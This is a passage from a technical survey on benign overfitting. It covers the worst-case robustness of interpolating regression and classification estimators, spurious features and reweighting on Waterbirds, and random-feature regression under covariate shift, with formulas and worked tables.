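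The stored noise has squared length about nσ²/c, where c is again the total weak variance. Hao and Zhang prove a lower bound of this order. If the noise variance σ² is much larger than c/n, the length grows without limit, and the worst-case risk diverges for every fixed a > 0 even though the excess risk tends to zero.

This requirement on the noise is weak. If a fixed amount of signal lies in strong directions of bounded variance, benign overfitting already requires c/n to tend to zero, so any constant noise variance eventually exceeds c/n. In the shared example, c/n is 0.1 and the noise variance is 1. If the noise variance were 0.01, the squared length of the fitted coefficients would be about 1.0, the same as that of the true coefficients, and the worst-case risk at a = 0.5 would be only about 0.34.

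Choosing another linear interpolant does not help, because none has a smaller norm than the minimum-norm interpolant. In the shared example, every linear rule that fits the 100 labels exactly therefore has a worst-case risk of at least 2.6.

Ridge regression does not fit the training data exactly, which helps considerably. The next table uses the same growing version of the shared example, with n² weak directions of variance n^(−1.5), Gaussian inputs and a disturbance of length 0.5.

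| Estimate | Excess risk, n = 100 | Worst-case risk, n = 100 | Excess risk, n = 10,000 | Worst-case risk, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True coefficients | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| All coefficients zero | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Interpolant | 0.059 | 3.3 | 0.0007 | 25 |
| Ridge, best λ for worst-case risk | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.045 | 0.39 |
| Principal component regression | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.0006 | 0.27 |

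The best ridge penalty is about 65 at n = 100 and 2,600 at n = 10,000. At the larger sample size, ridge regression cuts the worst-case risk from 25 to 0.39, but its excess risk is about 65 times that of the interpolant.

Hao and Zhang prove that, under certain conditions, ridge regression cannot avoid this trade-off. For every choice of λ, either the excess risk (in units of ‖θ*‖²) grows without bound relative to the interpolant's, or the worst-case risk diverges. They describe the result in their abstract as showing that the two risks cannot both be small, but the theorem is weaker because it concerns how fast the excess risk vanishes. In the example above, a penalty that grows like n^0.8 sends the excess risk to zero and keeps the worst-case risk bounded, though the excess risk falls much more slowly than it could.

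The conditions require the variances and the true coefficients to fall off slowly, so that any penalty strong enough to suppress the noise also removes a lot of signal. The label noise must be small enough not to hide the signal. One example that meets the conditions has i-th variance i^(−(1 + 1/√n)), i-th squared coefficient 1/(i log²(i + 1)), and noise variance n^(−1/4). The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The shared example fails the first condition because all its signal lies in five directions, but ridge regression involves the same trade-off there.

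Principal component regression, which drops the weak directions altogether, again avoids the trade-off. Hao and Zhang acknowledge that such truncation works when the variances or the coefficients fall quickly, but object that users rarely know how many directions to keep. This objection is fair for photographs but weaker for the shared example, where the gap between the fifth and sixth variances is obvious. They also note that the trade-off disappears if the true coefficients tend to zero, since shrinkage then loses little. Finally, they extend the divergence result to wide two-layer networks.

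### Harm without label noise

Label noise causes the divergence. Without noise, the interpolant is the projection of θ* onto the span of the training inputs, so its norm never exceeds that of θ*. Hao and Zhang conclude that a noise-free interpolant is always robust, but Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) had already proved, in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, that adding a positive ridge penalty gives a lower worst-case risk than such an interpolant.

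The papers define robustness differently, so their results do not contradict each other. Hao and Zhang allow every disturbance up to length a. Even the true coefficients then have a worst-case risk of a²‖θ*‖², and an estimator counts as fragile only if its worst-case risk grows without bound. Donhauser and colleagues allow only disturbances perpendicular to θ*. These leave the true label unchanged, so the true coefficients have a worst-case risk of zero, and any component of θ̂ perpendicular to θ* raises the estimator's worst-case risk.

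Projection gives the interpolant a part perpendicular to the true coefficient vector θ*. If the inputs have variance 1 in every direction and ‖θ*‖ = 1, the interpolant keeps a fraction n/p of θ*, and the perpendicular part has squared length (n/p)(1 − n/p). A small ridge penalty λ shrinks both parts. For ordinary prediction without noise, the gain from shrinking the perpendicular part and the loss from shrinking the signal cancel to first order, so λ = 0 is best. The disturbance gives extra weight to the perpendicular part, so the best penalty becomes positive.

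The exact large-sample formula of Donhauser and colleagues makes it possible to see how much this matters. For disturbances of length 0.4 it gives:

| Features per sample | Interpolant | Best ridge penalty | All coefficients zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.75 (λ ≈ 0.2n) | 1 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 0.98 (λ ≈ 8n) | 1 |

The effect is modest, unlike the divergence that noisy labels cause. With five features per sample, the interpolant does worse than predicting zero, and the best penalty does only slightly better than predicting zero.

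A penalty helps even when the disturbances are not restricted to perpendicular ones, because a small λ still shortens the noise-free interpolant in proportion to λ while raising its excess risk only in proportion to λ². The restriction lowers the standard of comparison from a²‖θ*‖² to zero.

Donhauser and colleagues also link worst-case disturbances to covariate shift. Moving an input perpendicular to θ* has the same effect whether its label is kept or recomputed from the moved input. They show that robustness to such moves implies robustness to any perpendicular shift of the test inputs' mean by the same length.

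They find a similar pattern in classification, where the model can interpolate even when trained on worst-case inputs. In simulations with 1,000 samples and eight times as many features, stopping gradient descent early or adding a ridge penalty lowered both the ordinary and the worst-case error of logistic regression.

### Small changes to every coordinate

So far a has limited the Euclidean length of the disturbance. If each coordinate can instead change by at most b, the most harmful disturbance moves every coordinate by b, in the direction given by the sign of its coefficient. This changes the prediction by b times the sum of the absolute coefficients, ‖θ̂‖₁. More generally, Ribeiro and Schön show that the relevant norm of θ̂ is the dual of the norm that limits the disturbance.

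The choice of norm matters greatly for an interpolant, because its stored noise consists of many tiny coefficients. In the shared example, suppose that the features are the strong and weak directions themselves and that the signal is spread equally over the strong ones. The absolute values of the true coefficients then sum to about 2.2, and those of the interpolant's coefficients to about 250. A change of 0.005 in every coordinate has Euclidean length 0.5 and is less than a sixth of a weak feature's standard deviation. In the worst case, it adds about 0.0001 to the squared error of the true coefficients and at least 1.5 to that of the interpolant. The ratio of these increases is above 10,000, compared with about 10 for Euclidean disturbances.

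Ribeiro and Schön use this difference to explain why researchers disagree about whether more features make a model robust. With independent features of variance 1, the squared Euclidean length of the interpolant tends to ‖θ*‖²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1), which falls as features are added. In their simulations, the absolute sum is about 0.8√p times the Euclidean length, so it stays of order √n however many features there are. The key step is a conjecture supported by experiments.

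However, much of the robustness gained from a shorter vector can come from learning less. With ‖θ*‖² = 2 and σ² = 1, going from 3 to 10 features per sample reduces the squared length from 1.17 to 0.31 but raises the excess risk from 1.83 to 1.91, close to the 2 of a model that always predicts zero.

The effect of a disturbance also depends on the units of the inputs. Adding features of variance 1 makes the inputs longer, so a disturbance of fixed length becomes relatively smaller. If all inputs are divided by √p to keep their length constant, the squared length of the interpolant tends to n(‖θ*‖² + σ²) as p grows, rather than to zero, and this limit increases with the number of samples n. The expression nσ²/c for stored noise explains both cases, because the total weak variance c grows with p when each feature has variance 1 but stays fixed when the features share a constant total.

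Constant-length inputs are even more vulnerable to disturbances limited in each coordinate. Ribeiro and Schön simulated features that were noisy measurements of 20 hidden variables, with 200 training samples. As they added features, the ordinary error and the worst-case error for Euclidean disturbances fell, but the worst-case error for coordinate-wise disturbances grew in proportion to the number of features, p. That coordinate-wise error stayed roughly constant when they scaled the inputs to keep the largest coordinate constant instead of the length.

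A predictor can have this vulnerability without interpolating. In another of their examples, each of p features equals y/√p plus independent noise of variance 1/p. Summing the features with weight 1/√p each predicts y with a squared error of 1/p and involves no fitting to noisy data, but changing every coordinate by b still shifts the prediction by b√p.

For constant-length inputs, ridge regression did not stop the sum of the coefficients' absolute values from growing at any penalty tested. The lasso stopped the growth because it penalises that sum directly.

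### Training against worst-case disturbances

A more direct remedy is adversarial training, which fits the model to the worst-case version of each training example. For a linear model with Euclidean disturbances up to length δ, it minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (|yᵢ − xᵢᵀθ| + δ‖θ‖)².

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) prove in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* that, for small δ, adversarial training returns exactly the minimum-norm interpolant, even though it penalises long coefficient vectors.

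The reason is that the absolute value has a kink at zero. If θ fits the training data exactly, shortening it a little lowers the objective by an amount proportional to δ², but the resulting training errors raise it by an amount proportional to δ. When δ is small enough, the increase exceeds the decrease for every possible change to θ. An ordinary ridge penalty has no such threshold, because tiny errors add almost nothing to the objective once squared, so any positive λ moves the solution away from interpolation.

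The threshold can be computed from the training data. For Euclidean disturbances it is ‖θ̂‖ / (n‖(XXᵀ)⁻¹y‖∞), where ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute entry. In the shared example this is typically about 0.12. Adversarial training against shorter disturbances doesn't change the fitted model, so its worst-case risk at length 0.5 remains 3.3. Another result of Ribeiro and colleagues implies that training against disturbances longer than about 1.0 sets every coefficient to zero.

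They present the equivalence partly as good news, since it makes the interpolant the solution to a robust training problem. They use it to bound how much a worst-case disturbance of length a can increase the root of the test error. Because the training errors are zero, the bound simplifies to a‖θ̂‖, which already follows from the formula at the start of this section. It is reassuring only when ‖θ̂‖ is small. The equivalence also requires the norms to match. Training against small changes in every coordinate returns the interpolant with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, not the one with the smallest Euclidean length.

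Results are more favourable for classification. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) study two clusters of inputs centred at μ and −μ, with sub-Gaussian noise in each of p coordinates and a small fraction η of wrong labels. They prove that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit all the labels, including the wrong ones, while both their ordinary and worst-case error rates approach η. No classifier could do much better, because a fraction η of the test labels is also wrong.

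The proof requires p to exceed n² by a logarithmic factor, and ‖μ‖ to grow faster than p^(1/4) but no faster than √p. The disturbance must be shorter than a constant and no larger than the margin of the training data. In simulations with 50 training samples and 10% wrong labels, the worst-case error fell steadily towards 10% as p grew, provided ‖μ‖ was p^0.3 or p^0.4. When ‖μ‖ was p^0.2, the error fell at first and then rose.

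Hao and Zhang consider this consistent with their own theorem, because Chen and colleagues assume little label noise. How error is measured and the growing separation of the clusters matter at least as much. A disturbance changes a linear classifier's answer only if it is longer than the distance from the input to the decision boundary, and multiplying all coefficients by ten does not change that distance. In this model, the distance from a cluster's centre to the boundary is of order ‖μ‖²/√p, which grows without limit under the conditions of the theorem, so disturbances of fixed length eventually become harmless. In regression, by contrast, every change in the prediction affects the error, and larger coefficients make those changes larger.

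### Interpolation by nonlinear methods

A linear function has the same slope everywhere, so if it is steep in order to fit noise at the training points, it is steep everywhere else too. A nonlinear method could confine the effect of the noise to narrow spikes around the training points. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, ask whether any interpolating method can be robust in this way.

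In this setting, the inputs are spread fairly evenly over a cube of fixed dimension d, and the true function is smooth. Earlier work had shown that, without disturbances, the best interpolating methods converge at the same rate as the best methods of any kind. Interpolating methods can fit the data points with spikes so narrow that a new input almost never falls on one.

A disturbance can move the input onto a spike at a training point, where the prediction equals the noisy label. If the disturbance can move each input by up to r, about nr^d training points lie within reach. When nr^d is small, Gaussian label noise adds an error of order nr^d to the lowest worst-case risk that any interpolating method can guarantee. When nr^d is of order 1, this risk no longer tends to zero. When nr^d is larger than a multiple of log n, the risk grows like log(nr^d), and predicting zero everywhere would be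 better. Methods that do not interpolate have none of these extra errors.

More data can make an interpolating method less robust because it adds spikes, and a disturbance of fixed length then reaches more of them. Peng and Yang call this effect the "curse of sample size". Methods that fit every label to within a constant multiple of σ suffer the same extra error, even if they don't interpolate exactly. To avoid it, a method must leave errors of order √(log n) at the training points, about the size of the largest noise values in the sample.

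Their simulations include a cubic function on the interval from −2 to 2, with 80 training samples and noise variance 0.5. These are median errors over 100 repetitions:

| Method | No disturbance | Disturbances up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial, not interpolating | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| The same, altered to fit every label to within 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial that interpolates | 0.093 | 0.827 |
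| Nearest neighbour | 0.534 | 0.959 |

The interpolating local polynomial is nearly as accurate as the ordinary one on undisturbed inputs, but its error is more than five times as large once inputs can move by a little over 1% of the interval.

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, made a similar argument for classification. Suppose that a few small balls, each containing inputs of only one class, cover much of the distribution. With enough training data and randomly flipped labels, every ball will probably contain a mislabelled example. Any classifier that fits the labels exactly is then wrong at that example, and a disturbance no larger than the ball's diameter can move any other input in the ball to the same point.

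This does not conflict with the result of Chen and colleagues, because in their model two training points are typically a distance of order √p apart, and a short disturbance cannot move a test input as far as a mislabelled example. Peng and Yang likewise find that a higher dimension can help interpolating methods. With 1,000 samples, the critical disturbance n^(−1/d) is 0.001 in one dimension and about 0.5 in ten.

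The shared example has 10,005 dimensions, and its inputs are typically about 5.5 apart, so a disturbance of length 0.5 leaves a new input far from every training point. The interpolant is fragile to such disturbances because it is linear. Adding a narrow spike at each training point to the principal component fit would give a nonlinear interpolant that fits all 100 labels and has practically the same worst-case risk as the principal component fit, about 0.46.

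Bubeck and Sellke's "law of robustness" is often quoted in favour of very large models. It sets a lower limit on the steepest slope of any function that fits noisy data, and the limit falls as the number of parameters rises. Peng and Yang summarise this line of work as showing that overparameterisation is necessary for a bounded slope. Hao and Zhang present their theorem as refuting the natural conjecture that overparameterisation with benign overfitting would also bring robustness. The theorem does refute that conjecture, but it is consistent with the law, which gives a necessary condition for robust interpolation, not a sufficient one. For n training points of dimension p, the law requires roughly np parameters. A linear model has only p, and adding parameters also adds input dimensions, so it falls short by a factor of n however many features it has.

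## Classifiers that must ignore a spurious feature

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. The background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in most training pictures but not in every group of test pictures.

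A standard image network trained until it classified all 4,795 training pictures correctly was right on 97.3% of test pictures, with each group weighted by its share of the training set. In its worst group, it was right on only 60.0%. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has just 56 training pictures. These test pictures come from groups that were rare in training and were not chosen to fool a particular model, unlike the worst-case disturbances of the previous section.

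### The maximum-margin separator

A linear classifier with labels +1 and −1 predicts the sign of xᵀθ. The classification counterpart of the minimum-norm interpolant is the maximum-margin separator, the shortest θ for which yᵢxᵢᵀθ ≥ 1 on every training example. The nearest training example then lies 1/‖θ‖ from the decision boundary, so the shortest θ gives the widest margin.

The minimum-norm interpolant of the same labels satisfies these conditions with equality. The two vectors coincide if yᵢ[(XXᵀ)⁻¹y]ᵢ is positive for every i, which holds when XXᵀ is close enough to a multiple of the identity.

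Gradient descent leads to the maximum-margin separator without any explicit penalty. On separable data, the logistic loss keeps falling as θ gets longer, so θ never converges, but Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that its direction converges to the separator's.

### One stable feature and one that changes

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, ask whether any separator, not just the one with the widest margin, can ignore a spurious feature. Their inputs have the form

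x = y(μ + hν) + noise,

where μ is the stable feature, ν is the spurious one and the two are perpendicular. The number h, between −1 and 1, depends on the environment, such as the hospital that took an X-ray. The learner gets N₁ examples from an environment with h₁ = 1 and N₂ from another with h₂, and knows which is which. The noise is Gaussian in d dimensions and has an average squared length of 1.

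In this model, a classifier is invariant if νᵀθ = 0. Several fairness and robustness criteria reduce to this condition, including equal error rates across groups and calibration in every environment. Wald and colleagues measure failure by the robust error, the highest error rate over all h between −1 and 1.

They prove that for suitable lengths of μ and ν and a large enough d, three things hold, each with probability at least 99%:

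- A simple two-stage method has a robust error below any chosen target.
- Separating the training data is easy, and averaging the vectors yᵢxᵢ already does it.
- Every learning rule that separates the data with a margin of at least m has a robust error of at least 1/2.

The proof of the third result starts by discarding the part of θ outside the span of the training inputs, which leaves θ = Σ βᵢyᵢxᵢ. The directions of μ and ν are random, so a learner can only guess at their components outside the span, and in high dimension a guess is nearly perpendicular to both.

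The noise vectors in different examples are also nearly perpendicular, so the score yᵢxᵢᵀθ is about βᵢ plus the contributions of μ and ν. Under the theorem's conditions, both features are too weak to supply the margin alone, so the coefficients βᵢ in the first environment must add up to at least about N₁m. Each of those examples contains a copy of ν, so fitting them adds a multiple of ν to θ. The second environment cannot cancel this component unless h₂ is clearly negative. If ν is sufficiently longer than μ, νᵀθ is at least as large as μᵀθ, and the classifier is wrong at least half the time at h = −1.

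The vector μ is an invariant separator in this setting, but no method can reliably distinguish it from the other separators using the available data.

### Dimension and sample size

The theorem requires more than 65 examples from each environment and a margin m of at most 1/(4√N), where N = N₁ + N₂. It also requires

h₂ > −N₁m/√(288N₂) and ‖ν‖²/‖μ‖² ≥ C(1 + √N₂/(N₁m)),

with C a constant. Both squared lengths must be at most of order 1/N. The dimension must be at least of order N², and higher still if the margin is very small or the target for the two-stage method is strict.

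With N₁ = 800, N₂ = 100 and the largest permitted m, the theorem requires the spurious feature's squared length to be 2.5 times that of the stable one and the dimension to be around 810,000, both ignoring constants. It also requires h₂ to be above −0.04, so it covers a second environment where the spurious feature is absent, but not one where it is strongly reversed, unless N₂ is tiny compared with N₁. Wald and colleagues conclude that no interpolating rule can be consistently invariant. This holds for guarantees over all such problems, but some individual problems do have invariant separators that a learner can find.

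Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, describe another barrier, which avoiding interpolation would not remove. In some problems, exhaustive search can find the invariant feature from a moderate number of samples, but no fast algorithm can if a related problem of recovering sparse signals is as hard as researchers believe.

### The two-stage method

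Wald and colleagues split each environment's data in half. They use one half to fit a separate classifier to each environment, averaging yᵢxᵢ to get θ₁ and θ₂. They then use the other half to choose two numbers, v₁ and v₂, and return v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂. Among the combinations that give positive examples the same average score in both environments, they choose the one that fits the labels best.

With unlimited data, the invariance condition becomes v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ = 0, which cancels ν. For example, if h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1/2, then setting v₁ = −1/2 and v₂ = 1 leaves μ/2. The invariance condition has an effect because the second stage fits only two numbers and so cannot interpolate. The guarantee requires h₁ and h₂ to differ by more than 0.1 and both features to be strong enough relative to the noise.

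Simulations compared the two-stage method with ordinary training and five methods designed for robustness or invariance, over 15 random draws with N₁ = 800, N₂ = 100, h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 and ν twice as long as μ. When the dimension d was low, the five methods had much higher robust accuracy than ordinary training. As d grew, all five reached perfect training accuracy and lost this advantage, while the two-stage method did not interpolate and stayed robust.

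At large d, the minimum-norm interpolant weights all examples about equally, so the spurious feature contributes 4 × 800/900, or about 3.6, times as much to its score as the stable feature. When h₂ = 0, the two-stage method's condition sets v₁ to zero, which discards the classifier fitted to the larger environment.

On Waterbirds, Wald and colleagues fitted logistic regression to between 50 and 2,500 random features of each picture and averaged the results over 25 runs. They measured the difference in the rate of missed waterbirds between the two backgrounds. A penalty on this gap reduced it until the model began to interpolate, at about 1,000 features. Beyond that point, the penalty no longer reduced the gap. With the two-stage method, the penalty reduced the gap by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

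A relative reduction of 20% is modest. Both stages of this experiment used the whole training set because the rare groups were too small to split. The second stage therefore used scores on examples the first-stage classifiers had already fitted, which may have weakened the correction.

### Reweighting rare groups

A more common remedy is to give rare groups more weight in the training loss. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the effect of weighting fades as training continues. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly changed the predictions early on, but the two had no clear relation after 1,000 passes through the data. Networks trained with different weights agreed on 82% of test labels on average, about as much as networks that differed only in their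 random starting point (78%).

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formally analyzes why reweighting the training examples can leave the learned solution unchanged, and *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis to weights that change during training. In linear regression, reweighted gradient descent from zero stays in the span of the training inputs, so it converges to the same minimum-norm interpolant as unweighted gradient descent, as long as the weights settle at positive values. With logistic loss, it converges to the direction of the maximum-margin separator. Zhai and colleagues prove a similar result for regression with very wide networks.

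An explicit penalty lets the weights back in. If example i has weight qᵢ and Q is the diagonal matrix of these weights, weighted ridge regression gives

θ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λQ⁻¹)⁻¹y.

Each example has its own penalty λ/qᵢ. The weights disappear from the formula when λ = 0 and have little effect when λ is small.

A version of Wald and colleagues' model shows how large λ must be. It has 950 common examples with h = 1, 50 rare ones with h = −1, and a million noise dimensions, with ‖μ‖² = 0.001 and ‖ν‖² = 0.004. A classifier that used μ alone would make almost no errors. The table gives the spurious feature's contribution to the score as a multiple of the stable feature's. When this multiple is above 1, the classifier misclassifies nearly all new rare examples.

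| λ | No weights | Rare examples weighted 19 times | Residual on common training examples, with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 0.97 |

At λ = 0, the fit gives each rare training example a score of exactly 1 but gives a new rare example about −0.27. The scores differ because the classifier fits the noise in the individual training examples. With weights, the classifier starts to get new rare examples right when λ is about 18, and by then the fitted scores of common training examples have dropped from 1 to about 0.18. This agrees with another theorem of Zhai and colleagues, under which a penalised, reweighted wide network stays close to the ordinary one unless the penalty clearly worsens the fit to the training data.

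Without weights, a stronger penalty makes matters worse, because the fit then relies more on whatever most examples have in common.

Early stopping works in a similar way. Starting from zero, the first step of gradient descent adds each training example in proportion to its weight. If the rare examples have a weight of 19, the rare and common groups contribute equally and ν cancels exactly. Without weights, ν contributes 3.6 times as much as μ. Further training brings both fits to the same ν-to-μ ratio of 2.0.

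### Penalties and early stopping on Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and their co-authors had seen this pattern in image networks in 2019. They compared ordinary training with group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which keeps moving weight towards the group with the highest training loss. These are the accuracies on the worst group of Waterbirds:

| Training | Standard penalty | Penalty 10,000 times larger | Stopped after one pass |
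|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.0% | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| Group DRO | 76.9% | 84.6% | 86.0% |

Under the standard penalty, both networks fitted every training picture. Sagawa and colleagues say that group DRO brought no improvement in that case. This is accurate for CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits on which both methods scored 41.1%, but on Waterbirds group DRO gained 17 percentage points. The theorems about infinitely long training do not rule out such differences in real networks.

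Fixed weights also worked with a tuned penalty and stopping time. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 63.7% to 88.0%, compared with 91.4% for group DRO. On a language task, however, fixed weights did slightly worse than no weights. The tuning used a validation set with group labels. For Waterbirds, that set was also balanced like the test set, and a user would rarely have such a validation set.

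Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 (ridge) penalty restored some of the effect of importance weighting, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, a student-style replication from 2025, reports mixed results.

In that 2025 project, an L2 penalty restored the effect when two classes of photographs were equally common, but not when one class was rare.

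### Margins, subsampling and retraining

Researchers can also change the criterion for fitting the training data. In the worked example, a separator whose scores are about seven times as large on rare training examples as on common ones has no ν component, yet still classifies every training example correctly. This is possible because ν is reversed in the rare examples, which puts the problem outside the theorem of Wald and colleagues. Zhai and colleagues list loss functions that enforce such larger margins for small groups, and others that decay more slowly, which makes the final separator depend on the weights.

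Throwing away common examples has a similar effect. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that large networks trained with reweighting had a worst-group error above 60% on CelebA, compared with 25.6% for the smallest network. When they trained a large network on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the data, the worst-group error was 15.1%. In the worked example, keeping only 50 common examples makes the two copies of ν cancel, and the interpolant makes almost no errors in either group.

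Later work mostly confirms that weights alone do not change the final separator. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) reaches this conclusion for upweighting and oversampling, and also analyses the benefits and drawbacks of discarding data. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) extends the result to a class of nonlinear networks, although weights may determine which separator is selected when several have equally wide margins.

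Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain why re-weighting helps early in training when some classes are rare. In their simplified network, the time needed to learn a distinction between classes is inversely proportional to a singular value of the label matrix. If common classes have ten times as many examples as rare ones, distinctions between rare classes take about three times as long to learn as those between common classes. Suitable weights equalise these times but do not change the solution the network eventually reaches. Their model has no spurious feature, so it supports the account of training speed but not any claim about backgrounds.

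The main limit on the negative result concerns models that cannot fit their data exactly. A popular method keeps a trained network fixed and refits only its last layer on held-out data, often with more samples than coefficients. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, prove that weighting works there but has to be stronger than usual. For two Gaussian classes and squared loss, let π be the share of the rare class, r the ratio of common to rare examples, and δ the number of coefficients per sample. The weight that equalises the two error rates is

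r + (r − 1)δ/(2π − δ).

With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the weight that equalises the errors is 7, whereas the usual choice would be 4. No finite weight equalises them once δ reaches 2π, so a rare class that makes up 5% of the data requires more than ten samples per coefficient. In this regime, weighting also works better than discarding data, the reverse of what Sagawa, Raghunathan and their co-authors found for large networks.

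*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) links much of the method's success to better group balance in the held-out data. If so, last-layer retraining helps partly for the same reason as subsampling.

### Invariance and accuracy on the worst group

The theorem of Wald and colleagues concerns invariance and the robust error over all values of h, including unobserved environments. Worst-group accuracy measures mistakes only in predefined groups, and a classifier can do well on it even if it isn't invariant and has a high robust error. If ‖ν‖² in the worked example is 0.001 instead of 0.004, the minimum-norm interpolant gives new common examples an average score of 0.66 and new rare ones 0.09. It clearly uses the spurious feature, but the noise in the scores is only about 0.02, so it classifies practically all examples in both groups correctly.

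Sagawa and colleagues (2020) prove that the maximum-margin separator can have a worst-group error of at least 2/3, while a reweighted model without the noise features stays below 1/4. A separator that uses the spurious feature has a shorter weight vector because it needs the noise features to fit only the rare examples, while one that uses the noisier stable feature needs them for a constant fraction of all examples. The theorem assumes at least 100 rare examples and at least 2,000 common examples for each rare one, so more than 200,000 in total. The Waterbirds dataset is far less unbalanced, so the theorem doesn't cover it and the evidence there is experimental.

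Relying on a spurious feature can also reduce test loss on the training distribution. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between this reliance and that loss. Choosing a penalty by validation on held-out data from the same distribution can therefore favour a classifier that relies on the background rather than the bird.

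## Random features and neural networks

In a linear model, adding a parameter also means adding an input dimension, so the linear theory does not show which of the two makes an interpolating model robust. A neural network, however, can gain millions of parameters while its input dimension stays the same. Random-feature regression lies between linear regression and a neural network and lets researchers vary the number of parameters and the input dimension separately.

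### Regression on random features

A random feature is a fixed nonlinear function h applied to a random linear combination of the d inputs. The j-th feature is h(wⱼᵀx/√d), where wⱼ has independent Gaussian entries. The model predicts with a weighted sum of p such features, and training fits only the weights in that sum. The model is therefore a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay at their random starting values.

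In *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) derive the exact error of this model under covariate shift, in the limit where n, d and p grow in proportion. They assume Gaussian inputs, labels that are a linear function of the inputs plus noise, and random true coefficients with no preferred direction.

When h is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the inputs have an average variance of 1, each feature behaves like the sum of a constant, half of its random combination, and a remainder that acts as noise. The remainder has 0.363 times the variance of the linear part. Remainders at different training points are nearly uncorrelated, so they add a multiple of the identity to the Gram matrix, just as weak directions do. With unlimited features, the interpolant therefore makes the same predictions on new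 inputs as ridge regression on the original inputs with λ = 0.363d. This holds even when d is smaller than n and no linear model could fit the labels exactly.

With more features than samples and no explicit penalty, the formula of Tripuraneni and colleagues takes the form

excess risk = E + A · n/(p − n).

Both E and A depend on the shift but not on p, and A is positive. Adding features therefore lowers the error toward the limit E on every test distribution. As usual, the error peaks where p is close to n. The proof assumes that the explicit penalty is zero, but numerical checks suggest that a small penalty does not change the pattern.

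### Easier and harder shifts

Tripuraneni and colleagues define a partial ordering of shifts. Let tᵢ again be the test variance along the i-th eigenvector of the training covariance. One shift is easier than another if the ratio of its tᵢ to the other's never falls as the training variance vᵢ rises, and its average test variance is no larger. An easier shift thus puts relatively more of the test variance in the directions where the training inputs varied most. The training and test covariances need not share eigenvectors.

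They prove that a harder shift never gives a lower error if the label noise is small enough. For ReLU features and a signal of variance 1, this holds for noise variance up to 0.363. The next table evaluates their formula for twice as many samples as input dimensions and a noise variance of 0.1. A third of the directions have training variance 2 and the rest have 0.5. The easy shift changes these variances to 2.5 and 0.25, and the hard shift to 0.5 and 1.25, so the average stays at 1. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1 in every column.

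| Features per sample | Easy shift | No shift | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.90 | 3.14 | 3.86 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Unlimited | 0.082 | 0.109 | 0.189 |
| Unlimited, best penalty | 0.061 | 0.079 | 0.134 |

Tripuraneni and colleagues conclude that overparameterisation makes the model more robust, because the gap between the shifted and unshifted errors shrinks as features are added. Here the gap falls from 0.72 to 0.08. But the relative increase in error under the hard shift grows from 23% with 1.1 features per sample to 74% with unlimited features.

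Both errors are linear in n/(p − n), so plotting one against the other for different numbers of features gives a straight line. Its slope is at least 1 for a hard shift and at most 1 for an easy one (1.21 and 0.93 in this example). Tripuraneni and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why, among image classifiers, one more percentage point of accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to come with about 1.7 more points on CIFAR-10.1, a separate test set with a natural shift. The agreement is only qualitative, since their model is a regression with random features and those classifiers learn their features.

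The ordering leaves many pairs of shifts incomparable, and which of those shifts does more harm can depend on the number of features or the choice of h. The limit on label noise also matters. Doubling the strong variances in the shared example and cutting the weak ones to a tenth counts as an easy shift, yet it raises the interpolant's error. The theorem does not cover that case because the condition allows no label noise for a linear model, which has no nonlinear remainder, and because the signal in the shared example has a preferred direction.

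### The best penalty with unlimited features

With unlimited features, the best total penalty is dσ²/‖θ*‖² on the scale of the equivalent linear fit. This is the earlier formula for signals with no preferred direction, where the number of coefficients is now the input dimension d. The nonlinear remainders contribute 0.363d of this penalty. If ‖θ*‖² is 1, the best explicit penalty is therefore d(σ² − 0.363), which is negative when the noise variance σ² is below 0.363. In the table it is −0.263d.

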